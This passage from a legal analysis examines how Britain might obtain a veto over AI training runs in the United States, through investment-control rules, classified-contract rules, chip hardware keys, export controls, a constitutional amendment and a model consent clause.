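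The committee's very broad definition of control, in the eCFR's *Control*, covers a power to decide important matters "whether or not exercised", and the power may come from a special share or a contract. Important matters include closing a research facility and choosing new lines of business. In one official example, a foreign company gains control of an American firm by buying only nine percent of its shares and getting vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. A British special share with a veto over training runs would probably count as control too.

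The US government itself holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that gives it consent rights over specified decisions, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

A contract that transfers no shares may escape this review. The committee's powers depend on a transaction, which FindLaw's *Transaction* defines to include mergers, investments, joint ventures and certain long leases, but not ordinary contracts. In one of its examples, even a foreign company's 99-year right to operate an American toll road is not a transaction if the American owner keeps enough responsibility for safety and can end the deal. Britain might therefore get a stronger veto by contract than by investment, with less federal scrutiny, though the committee might look for a way to review the contract if it came with any ownership interest.

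Companies that do classified work face a stricter rule. Under the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is under foreign control or influence if a foreign interest has power over its operations that could expose classified information or harm its performance of classified contracts. That power can come from a contract, and it counts even if the foreign interest has never used it. A company applying for access to classified information cannot get it until it fixes the problem. It might end the contract, or separate its classified work from the part of the business the contract covers.

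If the Texas company trained models for the Pentagon, a British veto over those runs would be a problem, though the company could ask Britain to exempt them. The U.S. Code's *Award of certain contracts to entities controlled by a foreign government* also bars the Defense Department from awarding contracts that require access to especially sensitive information to companies controlled by a foreign government, unless the Secretary of Defense finds a waiver essential to national security. It is less clear whether a veto over commercial runs alone would amount to control.

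In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending its checks for foreign ownership, control or influence beyond classified work. According to Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026), the rule would require disclosures from contractors with contracts worth more than $5 million. An AI company that sold the Pentagon an ordinary office assistant under such a contract could then have to report a British veto.

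These rules do not make an allied veto unconstitutional. Congress could exempt such a veto by statute, and it has already been more lenient toward some contractors with parent companies in close allies, including Britain. But a President who supported the veto would need to get the exemption before the company signed the agreement. Otherwise, one part of the government could punish the company for an arrangement that another part wanted.

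### A British key to American chips

A company could also give Britain an electronic key instead of a promise. If it did so voluntarily, the constitutional position would be much the same as for a contract. If Congress required the key, Britain would hold direct power over private machines in Texas, and a court would probably strike the requirement down. The company might win in court and still be unable to use its chips.

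A court ruling that Britain never had a right to the key would not by itself renew a locked chip's operating licence, partly for a mathematical reason. When a licence expires, the chip needs a renewal with a new digital signature, a number that in practice only the holder of the secret key can produce. A court order does not contain a valid signature, so the chip would reject it just as it would reject a forged renewal.

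A judge could try ordering someone to supply the renewal. US marshals cannot force an official in London to sign one, so the chip's manufacturer would be easier to reach. But the manufacturer could help only if the chip also accepted its updates, and designers who wanted a tamper-proof lock would try to prevent that. Engineers at the company using the chips might find a way to bypass the lock, perhaps by damaging some chips, or the company might have to buy new ones.

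What happens when a licence expires therefore matters more than any clause about lawsuits. If the chips shut down at once, a judge cannot keep them running while the parties argue. If they keep running for 60 days after Britain refuses, there is time for the company to ask for an emergency order and for the manufacturer to obey it.

A spare key inside the United States would make a court's ruling enforceable in practice. If the Secretary of Commerce held it, the President could override Britain's veto at any time by restarting the chips. If a private custodian held it and could release it only on a judge's order, the President could not lawfully use it over Britain's objection, but a company that won in court could restart its machines. Britain would still have to trust that no administration would seize the key in a crisis, and American officials could not use it for an urgent military run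 unless the law made an exception.

None of this would make a mandatory British key constitutional. It would only make the violation possible to repair.

### What allies can withhold

Allies can control what leaves their own territory without American permission. Taiwan makes most of the world's best AI chips, South Korea makes much of the memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Each of the three governments could block exports to a company that trained models without that government's approval.

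The ally would approve this arrangement, set the standard and make the final decision under its own law. The President could not overrule it but could threaten tariffs or withhold American technology in response. A lawsuit against the ally would probably fail quickly, because the ally would be exercising its own power at home, over which American courts have no general authority. The US government similarly attaches conditions to the foreign use of American chips.

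This leverage is almost immune to constitutional challenge, but it is clumsy. It affects future deliveries, and the Texas company may already have all the chips it needs. An ally could make buyers promise to use chips only for approved runs, but its main penalty for a broken promise would be to cut off later shipments and repairs. Britain has much less to withhold than Taiwan or the Netherlands. It could refuse to let the company sell the finished model in Britain, which might matter if the company wanted British customers.

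The legal position changes if the federal government enforces the ally's conditions. A federal rule that punished the Texas company for using Taiwanese chips without Taiwan's approval would be a consent condition imposed by US law, and all the usual objections would apply.

### Changing the Constitution

A constitutional amendment could settle whether Congress may give an ally a veto. It might read: "Congress may by law provide that an allied government's consent is necessary for the training of artificial intelligence systems dangerous to that ally." Two thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention called at the states' request, would have to propose the amendment, and 38 states would have to ratify it. No such convention has ever been held. The President has no formal role in the process.

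A judge could not then strike down a consent condition because it gave power to someone outside the government. But the sample sentence does not mention free speech, property or due process, so a company could still challenge the condition on those grounds. The sentence also lets Congress repeal the veto by ordinary legislation. Britain would prefer an amendment that created the veto directly, because it would also bind later Congresses, but Americans might come to regret being bound in this way.

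Partan's 1965 advice to amend the Constitution was legally sensible, but it is little help to anyone who wants a working agreement soon. Congress last sent an amendment to the states in 1978, and they did not ratify it.

### The forms compared

| Form | Who approves it | Who makes the final decision in US law | Can the President overrule the ally? | Standard | Probable result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
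| Self-executing treaty allowing foreign orders | President and two thirds of senators present | Foreign official | No, while the treaty lasts | Set by the treaty | Very probably invalid |
| US official may stop the run | Senate and Congress, or Congress alone | US official | Yes | Set by Congress | Almost certainly valid |
| US official must stop the run | Same | The ally, in practice | No | Set by the agreement | Probably invalid |
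| Consent condition | Congress | Commerce and the ally must both agree | No | Optional, but helpful | Uncertain |
| Joint commission whose approval is necessary | Senate or Congress | Commission majority | No | Set by the agreement | Uncertain |
| Foreign nominees as US officers | Congress; the President appoints | Board of US officers | Yes, by dismissing members | Set by Congress | Probably valid |
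| Sole executive agreement or pledge | President | US official | Yes | Often vague | A pledge is safe, but neither can bind the company alone |
| Voluntary contract | Company | Company, which risks damages | No, but security rules may block it | Set by the contract | Valid if the company was free to refuse |
| Hardware key that Congress requires | Congress | The ally | Only with a spare key | Whatever the law sets | Probably invalid, but the chips may stay off |
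| Ally's export controls | Ally | Ally, over its own exports | No, but the President can retaliate | Set by the ally's law | Almost no basis for a challenge |
| Constitutional amendment | Congress and 38 states | Whoever the text names | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Valid |

Where federal law gives the ally its power, a court would probably uphold the forms that let an American official overrule Britain. But those forms would fail Britain when it most needed them, because an administration would probably accept a British objection to a run it did not care about and reject one to a run it thought essential for beating China. If the agreement is meant to restrain Washington, a veto that Washington can overrule case by case does little to achieve that.

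Contracts and export controls seem to avoid this trade-off, since they are fairly safe in court and the President cannot simply overrule the ally. But their reach is limited, because a contract binds only a company that chose to sign it, and an export ban cannot switch off chips that have already arrived.

A law that made an American override slow and public would give Britain some protection. Congress could require the President to sign a finding, publish it and notify Congress 45 days before a run went ahead over a British objection. The law on contractors under foreign control already uses a 45-day wait for some waivers. The President would keep the final decision, which should satisfy most judges, but would have to defend it while the run was still on hold. A determined President could accept the political embarrassment and proceed, so Britain would have a strong political check but no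 legal guarantee that its objection would hold.

Withdrawing from the agreement is another way to override the veto. The ALI Adviser notes that presidents often claim the power to withdraw without Congress. If the veto is in a statute, withdrawal does not repeal it unless Congress has linked the two. A clause ending the veto when the agreement ends would give the President a way out and slightly strengthen the law in court. A six-month notice period would make withdrawal too slow to use for a single run.

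### A model consent clause

The clause most likely to survive while still letting Britain stop a run for a meaningful time would probably look something like this, in plain words:

1. Nobody may start a training run above a size that Congress sets without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. This ban does not cover runs for the US armed forces or intelligence agencies.
2. When the Secretary is ready to grant a licence, the British AI safety regulator receives the application. The licence takes effect after 30 days unless the regulator objects in writing.
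3. An objection counts only if it gives facts showing a serious risk that the model would help someone kill many people in Britain or disable essential services there. It must also explain why the company's safeguards are not enough.
4. An objection keeps the ban in place for 180 days. The regulator may renew it once if it has new evidence. It may not give orders to anyone in the United States or control any machine there.
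5. The company may ask a federal court to set aside an objection that is late, lacks the necessary facts or protects British companies from competition. The court must decide within 30 days.
6. If a court holds that Britain's objection cannot keep the ban in place, the objection becomes advice. The Secretary has 14 days to answer it publicly and may refuse the licence on the same safety grounds. Otherwise the licence takes effect.
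7. The clause expires after five years unless Congress renews it.

Britain could delay a run for almost a year, which in a fast-moving industry would often be enough to end it. The danger test limits Britain's power to runs that threaten harm on its own territory, as the 1909 treaty limited Canada's to cases affecting the water level on its side of the border. The military exemption avoids a dispute over the President's role as Commander in Chief, although an administration could abuse it by labelling a commercial run as military. Because the veto has an expiry date, a President who likes it cannot keep it forever by blocking repeal.

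The fallback in paragraph 6 borrows from the 1988 trade statute, but it lets the Secretary reject any objection instead of accepting them all in advance. When part of a statute is unconstitutional, courts consider whether they can remove that part and keep the rest, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The fallback spares them from guessing what Congress would have wanted. Without it, the Texas company could argue that Congress would not have wanted the licensing law without British consent, so the court should strike down the ban too.

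The strongest objection is that Britain's answer matters only after the Secretary has decided that the run is safe enough to license. If Britain then refuses, the company cannot train because a foreign official disagrees with an American one. The British official is applying a test that Congress wrote to a private business in Texas. After *Slaughter*, the company would argue that this is executive power beyond the President's control.

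The careful standard in paragraph 3 weakens the argument that the regulator is using only Britain's own power to refuse. The governor in the Wisconsin casino case had no such standard to apply. The more precisely Congress tells the British regulator what to look for, the more the regulator resembles an American agency. But if Congress removes the standard, the company can complain that a foreign official may stop its work for any reason. Letting the President reject the objection would largely solve the constitutional problem, but Britain would no longer have a veto.
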